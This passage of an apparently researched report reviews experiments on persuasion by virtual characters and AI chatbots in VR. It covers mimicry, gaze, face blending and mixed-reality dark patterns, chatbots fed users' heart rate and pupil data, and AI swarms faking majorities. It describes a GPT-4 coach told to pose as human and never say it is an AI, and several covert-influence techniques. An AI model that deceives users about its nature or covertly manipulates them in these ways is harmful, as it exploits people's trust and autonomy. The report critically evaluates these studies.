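The Stanford group's second idea concerned eye contact. A speaker in a physical room has to look away from some listeners to look at another, but in virtual reality each headset draws its own version of the speaker, so software can turn the speaker's face towards every listener at once. In *Non-Zero-Sum Gaze in Immersive Virtual Environments*, Beall, Bailenson and colleagues described the general principle that a system that tracks people's movements can change them before anyone else sees them. Bailenson and colleagues then applied it to persuasion in *Transformed social interaction, augmented gaze, and social influence in immersive virtual environments* (2005). A presenter read a persuasive passage to two listeners,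 sometimes with gaze altered so that each listener seemed to be the only one being looked at. Women agreed with the passage more in this condition than in the others.

A gain found in only one sex needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because testing subgroups makes a chance difference more likely. The presenter was also a real person. An AI character talking to a single customer doesn't need the technique, since it can already look at that customer all the time. The technique would matter more for a character addressing a crowd, for example at a virtual political rally.

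The third line of work used photographs instead of virtual reality. Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008), in *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, blended politicians' faces with those of more than 1,000 American voters, subtly enough that the voters did not notice. One experiment used Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, candidates for governor of Florida whom most people outside the state did not know. Voters preferred the candidate whose face had been blended with their own. In an experiment with George Bush and John Kerry, the blending swayed independents and weak partisans but not strong partisans. In a third experiment, with possible candidates for the 2008 presidential election, party and policy mattered more than facial resemblance, which helped mainly the less familiar politicians.

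Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them* interprets these results as evidence that a candidate's appearance can do little. That is fair for a presidential election, in which voters already know a great deal about the candidates. But a sales character is a stranger to the customer, and strangers gained most from the blending. Some headsets also hold the face data that blending requires. Apple's Vision Pro, for example, scans its owner's face to build a likeness for video calls. However, the voters judged still pictures, and a preference between two photographs may not last through several minutes of conversation about the price of a car.

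### Later tests of mimicry

*Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016) reports two careful follow-ups to the copying experiment. Participants sat at a desk facing a projector screen, where a life-sized woman appeared to sit across the desk from them. The participant and the character took turns describing photographs for 30 seconds at a time. Sensors on the participant's forehead and upper back let one character mirror their head and torso movements after a delay of one or three seconds. Another character used recorded movements.

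In the first study, 50 people who had not noticed the copying rated their rapport with the characters on a scale from 0 to 1. The copying character averaged 0.69 and the other 0.63. The difference was statistically significant, but the evidence was weak, because the data were only about three times as likely if copying had an effect as if it had none. Copying made no significant difference to trust, feelings of similarity or how smoothly the conversation seemed to go.

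Hale and Hamilton then ran a second study, registering their predictions and analysis in advance. It had 40 participants, from Europe and East Asia, and four characters, two who looked European and two who looked East Asian. They calculated that the study had a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first study. Copying had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust, whichever region the character seemed to come from. Rapport averaged 0.71 with the copying characters and 0.70 with the others. Participants also walked through a virtual maze in which the characters gave them directions, which was the closest either study came to testing persuasion. Participants took the advice about 63% of the time, whether or not the character had copied them.

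The second study deserves more weight because its analysis was fixed before the data were seen. However, it does not directly repeat the Stanford experiment, which used a headset and an agent that argued for a policy. Hale and Hamilton's results count against the usual explanation for the Stanford result, which is that copying creates rapport and trust. People could still, in principle, agree more with an agent that copies them without feeling closer to it.

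Other groups have also had mixed results. Hale and Hamilton describe a study by Verberne and colleagues in which copying increased liking and trust for one virtual character but not for another that used the same software. When Verberne's group combined copying with a similar appearance and similar goals, only some measures of trust improved.

The direction of the copying may explain part of this. If a person tilts her head to her left, a mirror-wise copy tilts to its own right, as a reflection would, while an anatomical copy tilts to its own left. In *The Reverse-Chameleon Effect*, a conference abstract, people talked face to face with a virtual human that copied their head movements with a two-second delay. They felt more positive about the virtual human when the copying was mirror-wise and less positive when it was anatomical.

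The kind of mimicry that people like is also the kind they notice most, which is a disadvantage for anyone using it to manipulate them. Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting digital chameleons*, found that people were more likely to detect an agent that mirrored their head movements than one that copied them in the same anatomical direction or on a different axis. Delay also affects detection. In Hale and Hamilton's first study, 11 of 36 people noticed the copying when the delay was one second, but only one of 26 did when it was three seconds. In the second study, which also used a three-second delay, eight of 48 noticed.

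Hale and Hamilton left these people out of their main results, and so did the Stanford researchers. That makes sense for studying an unconscious process, but a company's sales depend on these customers too. If copying slightly pleases five customers and puts off a sixth, it may not increase sales.

Copying that goes unnoticed can make an agent seem human. In another experiment in the 2008 paper, pairs of people tried to distinguish each other from a computer agent using only one simple kind of movement. When the agent copied them, they mistook it for the other person more often than if they had guessed at random.

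### Characters driven by language models

The characters in these experiments could not answer questions. In *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality*, Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024) built one that could by connecting GPT-4 to a virtual health coach. The coach sat in a living room, followed the user with its gaze and roughly matched its lips to its words. They instructed it to build rapport by sharing stories about itself "as if you are human" and never to say that it was an AI. Forty people talked to a coach through a Meta Quest Pro headset, and 20 typed to a text chatbot with the same instructions. Each person chatted for five minutes to get acquainted and another five minutes about health and nutrition.

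The headset users reported a stronger sense of presence on all three of the study's measures, each scored from 1 to 5. Spatial presence, the feeling of being in the virtual place, averaged 3.57 in the headset and 2.35 in the chat. Co-presence, the feeling of sharing that place with the coach, averaged 3.49 and 2.58. Social presence, a sense of psychological connection, differed least, at 3.16 and 2.81. The headset users also spoke and listened while the chat users typed and read, so the results do not separate the effect of a visible body from the effects of voice and immersion.

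Lim and colleagues also measured behaviour by offering everyone a snack after the conversations, apparently as a thank-you, and recording whether they chose nuts or fruit snacks over biscuits. This is a good measure because participants did not know it was part of the experiment. However, the published analysis compares snack choices only among the headset users, to test whether a coach of the user's own gender was more effective. It therefore doesn't show whether a coach with a body changed people's snack choices more than a text chatbot did, or whether either changed them at all.

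Lim and colleagues had expected people to respond better to a coach of their own gender, in line with the idea behind the face-blending experiments. But the published regression coefficients imply that 14 of 18 people with a coach of the opposite gender took a healthy snack, compared with nine of 19 with a coach of the same gender. Lim and colleagues treat the difference as not significant, and with so few people it could easily be chance. Kantharaju, De Franco and colleagues (2018), in *Is Two Better than One?*, describe an older experiment with a similar pattern, in which female speakers persuaded men more and male speakers persuaded women more. The speakers were real people, humanlike virtual figures and cartoonish characters that resembled an ogre or a cat. How realistic they looked made no difference to how much they persuaded.

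Language models can also control how a character speaks and gestures. In *Dynamic Multimodal Expression Generation for LLM-Driven Pedagogical Agents* (Wan, Song and Yang, 2026), GPT-4o added tags to its answers that controlled when the voice software paused, slowed down or inserted an "umm", and when the animation software made one of nine gestures for thinking, emphasising or summarising. Thirty-six students wearing Quest 2 headsets asked the resulting virtual teacher questions. When its speech and gestures varied with the content, they found it more humanlike, felt more strongly that they were with someone, and were more willing to use it again. They also believed that it helped them learn more, but the study relied on questionnaires and interviews and did not test what they had learned. A seller could use the same tags to make a character slow down and lean in just before it mentions a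 discount, though the study did not test whether this would increase sales.

Donations are a stricter test of persuasion than questionnaires because they cost people money. Genç and colleagues measured charitable donations in two studies of conversational agents, presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2025 and 2026. The agents' behaviour affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

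### Characters that copy the user's pupils

People tend to trust faces with large pupils. In *Eye contact during virtual storytelling*, Fasya, van den Bos and colleagues (2025) tested whether a virtual human could benefit from widening its pupils when its listener's widened. They had 115 people watch six virtual humans on an ordinary monitor each tell a story lasting a little over two minutes. An eye tracker first recorded the listener's pupils for 20 seconds to measure their normal size and variation. Three of the virtual humans then widened their pupils two seconds after the listener's pupil size and speed of widening both rose more than two standard deviations above average. The other three widened theirs at preset times.

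After each story, participants rated the speaker and said whether they would like to meet the speaker again. They also played a game in which they could entrust the speaker with up to €6, in the hope of getting more back. Copying made no overall difference to a score combining the three measures. It was associated with higher scores only among people who looked at the speaker's eyes for much of the time, and this pattern came from their answers about meeting again. There was no similar sign that copying led people to entrust more money.

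In the fitted model, copying changes the combined score by −0.390 + 0.007*e* standard deviations, where *e* is the percentage of time spent looking at the speaker's eyes. The effect is negative until *e* reaches about 56. The average participant looked at the eyes 49% of the time, so the model predicts that copying would slightly lower the score for a typical listener. A more cautious reading is that the effect is too small and uncertain to rely on. The researchers added eye contact to their plan after registering it, and they did not control where participants looked. People who make a lot of eye contact may differ from others in ways that affect how they respond to copying.

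None of the participants guessed that the speakers were copying their pupils. Pupil copying is therefore much harder to notice than head copying, but there is less evidence that it works. In a headset, the character would also have to be close enough and drawn sharply enough for the user to see its pupils.

### Deceptive design in mixed reality

A persuader who controls what people see can also change the surroundings. Mixed reality glasses add virtual objects to the wearer's view of the real world. Designers could use these objects for dark patterns, which are tricks that websites use to get people to buy or sign up for things they didn't intend to. For *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios*, Meinhardt, Demharter and colleagues (2025) filmed a walk through a pedestrian zone in Augsburg, Germany, and edited the footage to look like the view through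 such glasses. They made 12 two-minute versions, applying four dark patterns to a restaurant, a pedestrian's shoes and a woman in the street.

| Dark pattern | Restaurant | Shoes | Woman in the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional manipulation | Images of food and the question "Are you hungry?" | A message that the shoes would look great on the viewer | Animated hearts and the words "She likes you" |
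| Forced registration | A virtual wall that blocks the view, with a charge for a premium table | A cover over the shoes until the viewer subscribes | A heart and a lock over her face until the viewer pays |
| Hiding information | A table booking that the viewer never requested | Shoes in the shopping cart without the viewer's approval | A ready-written message to her that sends itself if the viewer steps into a certain area |
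| Urgency | A countdown and a notice that one table is left | A countdown and a half-price "last chance" offer | Animated hearts and a countdown |

A thirteenth version showed only directions, the weather and facts about the surroundings. Seventy-four people in the United States watched all 13 videos online. Every dark pattern made them less comfortable than the plain version did, and more likely to feel that their freedom of choice was threatened. Their intention to use such glasses averaged 4.67 out of 7 after the plain video. It fell to 3.64 for emotional manipulation, which lowered it the least of the four patterns, and to 3.14 for forced registration. Viewers reacted especially badly to the hidden face and to the shoes that appeared in their cart.

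Viewers resisted "She likes you" much less. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that flattery made viewers more forgiving, and that this pattern could be more dangerous than the ones people hate. The videos contained no AI character, but the finding is relevant here because such a character could flatter its user directly and fit the compliment to the conversation.

Participants could not buy the shoes or book the table, so the study measured how they felt about the tricks, not whether the tricks worked. People can dislike a design and still give in to it, as many do with endlessly scrolling social media feeds. An earlier augmented reality experiment, which Meinhardt and colleagues cite, did record a choice. More people agreed to share personal data when the researchers placed a virtual menu behind a real object such as a street light, but that trick requires no character, conversation or body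 signals.

### Presence and persuasion

Many of these studies measure presence, partly because a short questionnaire can measure it. But a strong sense of presence need not change anyone's mind, since people can feel that a virtual salesman is standing in front of them and still think the car costs too much.

There are reasons to expect a link. Lim and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Skalski and Tamborini in which a stronger sense of social presence with a virtual agent went along with a stronger belief that blood pressure matters and a greater intention to have it tested. But even if presence does cause persuasion, a large gain in presence could produce only a small gain in persuasion. In Lim and colleagues' study, the headset raised social presence by about 0.55 standard deviations. Suppose that each standard deviation of social presence raises agreement with an argument by 0.2 standard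 deviations (an invented figure, though a plausible one). The expected gain in agreement is then

0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 standard deviations.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size at the usual 5% level, an experiment would need

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.11² ≈ 1,300 people in each group.

None of the headset studies described here had even a tenth as many participants, so their failure to find effects on behaviour doesn't rule out a small one. A small effect could be worth a lot to a company with millions of users.

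Presence could also work against a persuader. Kantharaju and colleagues describe an older experiment by Harkins and Petty in which people heard three arguments from either three speakers or one. Having more speakers made people think harder about the arguments, so three speakers were more persuasive than one when the arguments were strong and less persuasive when they were weak. If a lifelike character holds people's attention in a similar way, it would help a seller with a good offer and hurt one with a bad offer. It could have the opposite effect if the character's face or the virtual surroundings distract people from the arguments.

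People's own reports are a poor guide to how much a character has persuaded them. Kantharaju and colleagues had animated figures recommend invented films, either to the participant directly or to another figure while the participant listened. Participants preferred direct conversation, trusted the figures more in it and described it as more persuasive. But their measured opinions changed most when they overheard one figure persuading another. A virtual showroom could easily include a second, animated customer who questions the sales character and is persuaded while the real customer listens.

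Presence may matter most by making people willing to spend more time with a character. Students in Wan and colleagues' study were keener to return to the more expressive teacher, and text chatbots can already change people's minds without a face. If a lifelike character keeps a visitor talking for 15 minutes when a text box would have kept her for five, the seller has three times as long to make its case, even if each argument is no more convincing.

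## Does giving the agent body signals make it more persuasive?

The most direct test so far suggests that body signals make an agent more persuasive. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, people who argued with a chatbot found it more persuasive when it had access to their heart rate and pupil size, and they moved further towards its opinions. But the version with body signals also had extra instructions, so the signals may not have caused the difference. Experiments that isolate a single signal, by using a person's gaze to decide when to ask a question, have found effects of at most a few percentage points when all the data are included.

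### Four arguments in a headset

Wei and colleagues recruited 24 people aged 18 to 40 through university channels. Seventeen talked to the chatbot in Mandarin and seven in English. Participants first rated their agreement with 20 statements about AI ethics, education, the cost of living and social media on a scale from 1 to 7, then picked four topics on which they held a clear position. In each conversation, the participant stated a view aloud and GPT-4 Turbo argued the opposite for six to eight minutes. Participants had 50 seconds to answer each message. Afterwards, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness from 1 to 7 and rated their agreement with the original statement again.

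In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received a summary of the participant's heart rate and pupil size at every turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. In the other two, it received neither. Participants had one conversation of each kind before they knew about the sensing. The experimenter then told them the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size, and they had one more of each kind. So in one of these later conversations, participants believed the chatbot was receiving these signals when it wasn't.

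Participants wore the same headset throughout, so they couldn't tell from the equipment which version was running. Comparing each person's ratings across versions also controls for differences in how easily people are persuaded.

Wei and colleagues also used the 63 remarks from their preliminary test to choose the format of the signals. The five people who supplied the remarks had named the emotion they felt. GPT-4 Turbo answered each remark five times, each time with a different summary of the readings. The four judges, who didn't know which summary had produced which reply, voted for the reply that best matched the emotion. The standard deviation within the current turn won 153 of 252 votes. They didn't measure whether those replies were more persuasive.

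### How much ratings and opinions changed

Before disclosure, the chatbot with signals scored an average of 3.75 for persuasiveness and the chatbot without them scored 2.33, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Unequal numbers of people started with each version, but correcting for order only reduced the difference to 1.34. Both averages are below 4, the middle of the scale, so participants did not find either version very persuasive.

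Participants' opinions also moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had body signals (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07), averaged over conversations before and after disclosure. Wei and colleagues left out three conversations that began at the neutral midpoint, because the chatbot then had no opposing side to take. The other 93 divide as follows.

| | Moved towards the chatbot | No change | Moved away | Total |
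|---|---|---|---|---|
| With signals and instructions | 25 | 16 | 6 | 47 |
| Without either | 12 | 28 | 6 | 46 |

The odds of moving towards the chatbot are the number of conversations in which that happened divided by the number in which it didn't. The ratio of the odds in the two rows is

(25 / 22) / (12 / 34) ≈ 1.14 / 0.35 ≈ 3.2.

A statistical model that accounts for each person having several conversations gives almost the same odds ratio, 3.20, with an interval from 1.50 to 6.80. People moved in 53% of conversations with signals and 26% without, which is about twice as often, not three times.

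The table probably overstates how well both versions changed people's minds. Participants had chosen subjects they held clear views on, and someone who starts at 7 can only stay there or move towards the chatbot. People who give an extreme answer also tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. Both effects should apply about equally to the two rows, so they don't explain the difference between the rows.

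The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The ratings varied so widely that the difference in persuasiveness had to be at least 0.76 points to be statistically significant. A true effect of half a point would therefore have been significant only if the study overestimated it. The result for opinions is even more fragile, because its interval almost touches zero and the standard version of the method used understates uncertainty with as few as 24 participants.

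Each participant discussed a different topic in each conversation, which adds more noise because someone might have cared deeply about school examinations and hardly at all about social media. The results also come from a single language model, which OpenAI released in 2023. A newer model might make better use of the signals, or it might argue so well without them that they add little.

### Signals or instructions?

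The preliminary test covered all four combinations of signals and instructions, but the main experiment used only two. Neither study included sham signals (readings taken from another person or another time).

| What the prompt contained | Judgements that the reply had adapted to emotion | Average persuasiveness before disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Signals and instructions | 251 of 252 | 3.75 |
| Instructions only | 38 of 252 | Not tested |
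| Signals only | 7 of 252 | Not tested |
| Neither | 18 of 252 | 2.33 |
| Another person's signals and instructions | Not tested | Not tested |

Instructions alone rarely produced a visible adaptation, so the second column shows only that the model needed some numbers to adapt to. It doesn't prove that the speaker's own signals mattered. If the prompt had contained a stranger's heart rate from the week before, the model would probably still have inferred an emotion and chosen a tone to match. All 63 remarks came from moments when the speaker's heart rate was raised, so the preliminary test couldn't show whether the model would respond differently to a calm person.

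The instructions could have made the chatbot more persuasive for reasons unrelated to body signals. They told the model to think about the person before replying, which may have led it to read the person's words more carefully. They also told it to choose a tone, and a chatbot with any definite tone may be more convincing than one without. Wei and colleagues point out that some large studies of text persuasion found little benefit from tailoring messages to people when the generic prompt was already strong. Their comparison chatbot, however, had only been told to argue the opposite side in two sentences.

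The logs also show that, on average, 92% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark when it had no signals, compared with 68% when it had them. Without signals, it asked one participant whether the value of art was limited to human creation, then asked a second rhetorical question. With signals, it told another participant flatly that relying on AI tools weakens students' independent learning. Replies were about the same length in both versions, but conversations with signals were 0.77 turns shorter on average.

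This change of style might account for some or all of the effect. A question can lead people to restate their own view and find new reasons for it, which works against persuasion, while a flat statement can sound more confident. If that is the explanation, a developer could get the same result by telling the chatbot to ask fewer questions, even on a phone. It's impossible to tell from the logs, because nobody assigned the style at random. Some replies with signals were also rhetorical questions, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether style explains the effect.

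The experiment is a fair, if small, test of whether the whole package sells more than a plain chatbot, which is what a company would want to know. But a regulator considering whether to keep heart rate and pupil data away from apps needs to know what would happen if the seller lost the data and kept the instructions, and the experiment provides almost no evidence about that.

The chatbot had no visible figure, so the results also can't show whether a face would strengthen the effect of the signals, or whether people would more readily notice an agent's reactions to them in a figure than in a voice.

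The study does support the narrower claim that a developer with a commercial headset and an ordinary language model can use a listener's body signals in an argument without the listener knowing. It also supports the claim that the resulting chatbot can seem considerably more persuasive than a simple one. This evidence justifies a larger experiment but is too limited to estimate how many people such a chatbot would persuade.

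### What changed after disclosure

Ratings dropped once participants knew about the sensing. Adjusted for whether the chatbot received body signals, they averaged 2.84 and 3.24 in the first two conversations and 1.96 and 2.12 in the last two. The advantage of the version with signals shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33 (interval −0.11 to 0.78, which includes zero).

Ratings may well have dropped because people judge a persuader more harshly when they know what it is doing. Disclosure always came at the midpoint, because participants couldn't go back to being unaware, so anything else that changed between the second and third conversations could also explain the drop. The announcement may have led participants to think the experimenters expected them to be suspicious. A gradual loss of interest is less likely, since ratings rose slightly both before and after the announcement.

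The smaller advantage is also hard to interpret because average ratings were near 2 on a scale that starts at 1, leaving the version without signals little room to score lower. The gap could therefore have narrowed even if knowing about the sensing did not protect people from its effects.

Although the ratings changed, participants' opinions moved towards the chatbot's about as much in the second half of the session as in the first. Disclosure may therefore have led people to call the chatbot unpersuasive while it continued to change their answers. But with only 24 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate protective effect.

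Knowing about the sensing didn't help participants recognise it. One said they knew the chatbot was using body signals but couldn't tell how. On one view, an influence is manipulative if it would stop working once the target understood it. The experiment didn't test what full understanding would do, because participants knew the chatbot had their data but never learned how the data had shaped a particular reply.

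### Asking at the right moment

A character could also use the user's gaze to choose when to ask for a decision, without changing its arguments. *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze* (Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) tested this idea on an ordinary computer screen. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable", then saw two answers, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". The computer secretly picked one answer at random as the target. It prompted the participant to choose as soon as they had looked at the target for at least three quarters of a second and at the other answer for at least a quarter of a second.

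Twenty people chose the target in 58.2% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In a second experiment, 21 people could also answer before the prompt, and those who waited for it chose the target 55.4% of the time. None of them realised that their eyes controlled the timing. The direction of their gaze at the last moment predicted the choice better than the total time they had spent looking at each answer. This would make the method easy to apply in a headset, because the software would only need to detect which of two well-separated objects the person was looking at in that moment.

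These percentages exclude trials in which the participant's gaze did not satisfy the rule within three seconds. In those trials, the computer asked for an answer anyway, and the researchers discarded the trial. Newell and Le Pelley argued in 2018 that discarding these trials creates the appearance of an effect where none exists. People who firmly prefer the other answer tend to keep looking at it, so they don't look at the target long enough for their trials to be counted.

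An invented example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose the timing has no influence, and people choose the target in 50 of 100 trials. Twenty trials run out of time, and people choose the target in only four of those. They therefore choose it in 46 of the remaining 80 trials, or 57.5%, which is close to the figure in the first experiment.

Pärnamets and colleagues had checked for this in their original paper. When they included every trial, the figures fell to 53.8% and 53.3% but remained statistically significant. In their own experiment, Newell and Le Pelley found an effect on some perceptual judgements, but the effect on moral judgements disappeared when they counted all the trials.

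Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, tried to reconcile the two. They suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants, who came from a different culture, already had firm views on many of the original statements. So they selected 36 moral questions that split students at their own university almost evenly, and ran the experiment with 56 of those students. Counting all trials, the students chose the target 52.3% of the time, compared with 49% on factual and everyday questions that had not been selected for an even split.

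The 52.3% result was significant in a simple test but only marginal (*p* = 0.087) in a model that also allowed for differences between the questions. The replication isn't fully independent, since Spivey had worked on the original study. *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* (Falandays, Spevack and colleagues, 2021) also describes an experiment by Ghaffari and Fiedler that avoided the problem of discarded trials. In that experiment, the answers appeared and disappeared in the pattern of an earlier participant's gaze. People chose the earlier participant's answer 53% of the time on moral questions, but the method had no effect on questions that set self-interest against helping others.

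Falandays and colleagues explain with a simple model why only evenly balanced choices should be open to this influence. In the model, a person's preference *x* drifts over time, and a positive value favours the option on the left. While the person looks left, each step changes it by

*d*(*A*ₗ − *θA*ᵣ) + *W*,

where *A*ₗ and *A*ᵣ are the values of the left and right options, *d* sets the speed, *W* is random noise and *θ* is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts whatever the person isn't looking at. While the person looks right, the change is *d*(*θA*ₗ − *A*ᵣ) + *W*.

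When *θ* = 0.5 and both options are worth 0.5, the preference drifts by 0.25*d* a step toward whichever option the person is looking at, so the timing of an interruption matters a good deal. If the left option is instead worth 0.8 and the right one 0.2, the preference drifts left wherever the person looks, by 0.7*d* a step when they look left and 0.2*d* when they look right. In 50,000 simulated trials of each kind, the simulated person chose the target 56.1% of the time when the options were equal and 52.0% when they were unequal.

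These experiments are a much better test than Wei and colleagues' study because the wording stays the same and only the timing depends on the body signal. They suggest that a persuader could gain about two to four percentage points on choices that could go either way, and close to nothing where people have a firm preference. Among 1,000 customers evenly divided over whether to add floor mats to an order, that might mean 20 to 40 more sales. It would hardly help sell the car itself. Participants had to answer within moments, while a customer asked to sign for $38,400 can go home and think about it.

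### Earlier persuasive technology and newer chatbots

Researchers planned to use body signals in persuasive technology before chatbots could argue well, mostly for health purposes. In their review *Physiology-based personalization of persuasive technology*, Spelt, Westerink and colleagues (2022) distinguish adapting to a person's current state from adapting to how their body reacts to a message. An exercise app could do the first by waiting until its user is rested before suggesting a run, and the second by dropping a slogan that produced no reaction. Wei and colleagues' prototype is closer to the second, since it measured body signals from the moment each message appeared.

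Adapting to reactions works best if different tactics produce different reactions, but some evidence suggests they don't. When 56 people viewed messages about dental care that appealed to scarcity, commitment, popular opinion or authority, their body signals differed from those at rest, but the four tactics couldn't be told apart. Body signals were more useful for measuring resistance, since heart readings, combined with people's initial intentions, helped explain how strongly they resented an attempt to persuade them. Knowing when to back off might therefore be more useful to a seller than knowing which tactic caused a reaction.

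Almost nobody has tried this in shops. For *Biosignal-adaptive platforms* (2026), Nadj, Maedche and colleagues searched information systems and electronic commerce research up to September 2025 for systems that adapt to body signals in real time, and found three among 2,831 search results. One, by Tadson and colleagues, records brain activity through electrodes while a shopper compares products, and highlights a recommended product in green when the shopper seems overloaded. The researchers meant to help people facing too much choice, but a seller could use the same trigger to recommend whatever earns the most. Tadson and colleagues did not compare shoppers' choices with and without the feature. The other two systems were an auction game that taught players to stay calm and a video game that responded to its audience's heart rate.

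More chatbots have received their users' body signals since 2025, nearly always to help those users. Two 2025 papers on such systems did not measure persuasion. *Empathic Prompting* (2025) added readings of facial expression to a language model's prompt and reported that users found the system coherent and easy to use. *Empathetic Conversational Agents* (2025) compared versions of a digital human in a project that used brain and body signals to make its responses more empathetic.

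*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Wei and colleagues' design by comparing versions of a chatbot with and without body data. Sixty adults used a stress-support chatbot every other day for four weeks. For half of them, the chatbot also received sleep, heart rate and activity records from a ring, and openly discussed the data. In the final questionnaire, 44% of the ring group praised the chatbot's personalisation, compared with 14% of the other group. Stress fell by 14.2% in the ring group and 3.6% in the other group, but the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

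The groups also differed in ways unrelated to the data. Shimgekar and colleagues recruited each group with a separate flyer, one of which offered the chance to try a smart ring, instead of assigning people at random. The chatbot began each session with a personalized message in the ring group and a fixed template in the other. As in Wei and colleagues' experiment, people's impressions of the chatbot changed more clearly than the outcome it was supposed to affect.

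Sensing a user's gaze might give an agent more control of a conversation. In *From Gaze to Guidance*, which tested a reading assistant, users steered the conversation in 44% of cases when the assistant could track their gaze, compared with 67% when it couldn't. They also seemed confused less often, though that difference could be chance. Steering less is probably better for a reader who wants help, because the assistant offers the right explanation before they have to ask. But a showroom customer who steers less gives the sales character more say over whether they discuss the price. The steering result comes from one of several exploratory comparisons, and the study used a language model, not a person, to judge who was steering.

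## How serious is the risk?

AI chatbots can already sway opinions and small purchases without any body signals, so a persuasive character in a headset could do harm even if eye tracking didn't help it. People disagree about how much data on gaze, pupils and heart rate would add, and some expect a form of influence unlike anything before it. Experiments with text chatbots suggest that knowing more about a person makes a chatbot only a little more persuasive in a single conversation, but nobody has yet tested an agent that tracks the same person's body signals for months.

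### Rosenberg's thermostat

Louis Rosenberg, who built one of the first augmented reality systems in the early 1990s, has made the best-known case for alarm. In *The Metaverse as an AI-mediated Tool of Targeted Persuasion*, he argued that critics of headsets worried about surveillance but overlooked the danger of a company monitoring people and influencing them at the same time.

Rosenberg explains the danger with control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a system at a chosen setting. A thermostat measures a house's temperature, compares it with a target, and turns the heater on or off. In his version, the person replaces the house, the headset's sensors replace the thermometer, and a sponsor chooses the target. A television advertisement can't work this way because its makers finish it before anyone watches. He thinks such a feedback loop could become "the most effective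 form of targeted manipulation ever developed", and wants regulators to ban it.

In his main example, a man who is thinking of buying a car sits in a coffeehouse wearing AI glasses. While he looks the other way, the glasses add a realistic couple at the next table. They make small talk until his gaze or a slight smile shows that he is listening, and then they mention how happy they are with their new car. They stay on the car's performance if he pays more attention when they talk about the engine, and drop the sound system if his attention fades when they reach it. He never speaks to them and doesn't know that a sponsor paid for the conversation. This scenario gets some support from the experiment in which people's opinions changed most when they overheard one animated figure persuading another.

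The task is harder than the thermostat comparison implies. A thermostat can measure the temperature it controls, but the agent has to rely on a substitute such as attention, and the man may be listening closely because the couple annoys him. Rosenberg himself suggests that pupils might contract at a provocative remark, although arousal normally widens them. An argument is also less reliable than a heater, since it may do nothing or put the person off.

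Rosenberg also lists seven asymmetries, or advantages that the agent has over the user. The last column below is this report's assessment of each one.

| Asymmetry | The agent's advantage | Does it need body signals? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | It has records of the person's age, interests and politics, while its own persona is invented | No |
| Emotional | It can read the person's face and voice, while its own expressions are fabricated | Largely |
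| Continuity | It remembers which tactics worked before, even if it returns with a new face | Partly |
| Information | It can cite more facts than the person could check during the conversation | No |
| Strategic | Its training can cover sales, negotiation and psychology | No |
| Intelligence | It may reason and plan better than the person | No |
| Authority | People tend to defer to anything they regard as an expert | No |

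Most of these would apply equally to a chatbot on a phone. Some are also familiar from ordinary life. A car dealer, for example, knows more about cars and bargaining than most customers. But an AI could combine all seven in every conversation at very little cost, which no dealer can do. The list is therefore a good reason to worry about persuasive AI in general, but only the emotional asymmetry and, to some extent, continuity are reasons to worry more about headsets.

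### Fake majorities

A crowd of AI characters could also influence people without using eye tracking or biometrics. *Avatarobots and the crisis of democracy* (Vică, Uszkai and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "avatarobots" for digital agents that talk and behave like people, and sometimes look like them, while acting with little or no continuous human control. The paper argues that such agents could fabricate majorities in shared virtual spaces and pass for citizens with their own political views. This would distort the signals on which democratic legitimacy depends, such as visible public support. The paper proposes judging political speech in these spaces by whether somebody is responsible for it, whether it is insulated from economic domination, and whether others can verify where it came from.

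A fake majority can be easy to create. Suppose 40 real people attend a virtual town meeting and 14 of them, or 35%, support a new road. If the developer adds 20 AI characters who all support it, 34 of the 60 figures in the room, or 57%, will be in favour. An undecided visitor would see a majority for the road, and opponents might keep quiet because they think they have lost.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of much the same thing on social media in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. The Max Planck Society's summary of their article, *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy*, calls the main danger synthetic consensus, an illusion of widespread agreement that can shift opinions and norms. Virtual reality might make the illusion more convincing. Slater, Di Dalmazi and colleagues (2025) explain in their review of the metaverse that people tend to act as if virtual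 events were real when the surroundings respond to them naturally, even though they know otherwise.

Vică and colleagues point out that no true metaverse exists yet, only early examples. Someone who wants to fake a majority today can reach far more voters on ordinary social media. Their argument is therefore mainly a warning about what could happen if political life moved into shared virtual spaces, and it doesn't depend on headsets tracking their wearers' eyes.

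### The commercial motive

Companies have more immediate reasons to build persuasive characters. A company that earns money from purchases in its virtual worlds, for example, has a reason to want longer visits. In Citadel, one of the most popular worlds on Meta's Horizon platform, the time people spent rose by nearly 15% when AI-generated characters replaced its scripted ones, according to Meta (2025). Meta didn't describe a comparison group, so novelty or other changes to the world may account for some of the increase. People can also enjoy talking to a character without changing their minds about anything.

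The same announcement describes a tool for targeting customers by their behaviour. For example, a developer could offer a 50% discount to top spenders who haven't bought anything in the past 14 days. None of this involves body signals, but it shows that the platform's business already includes deciding which customers to approach, when, and with what offer.

An experiment with a text chatbot shows how much a seller could gain. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to choose one from a real catalogue. They randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who chose at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

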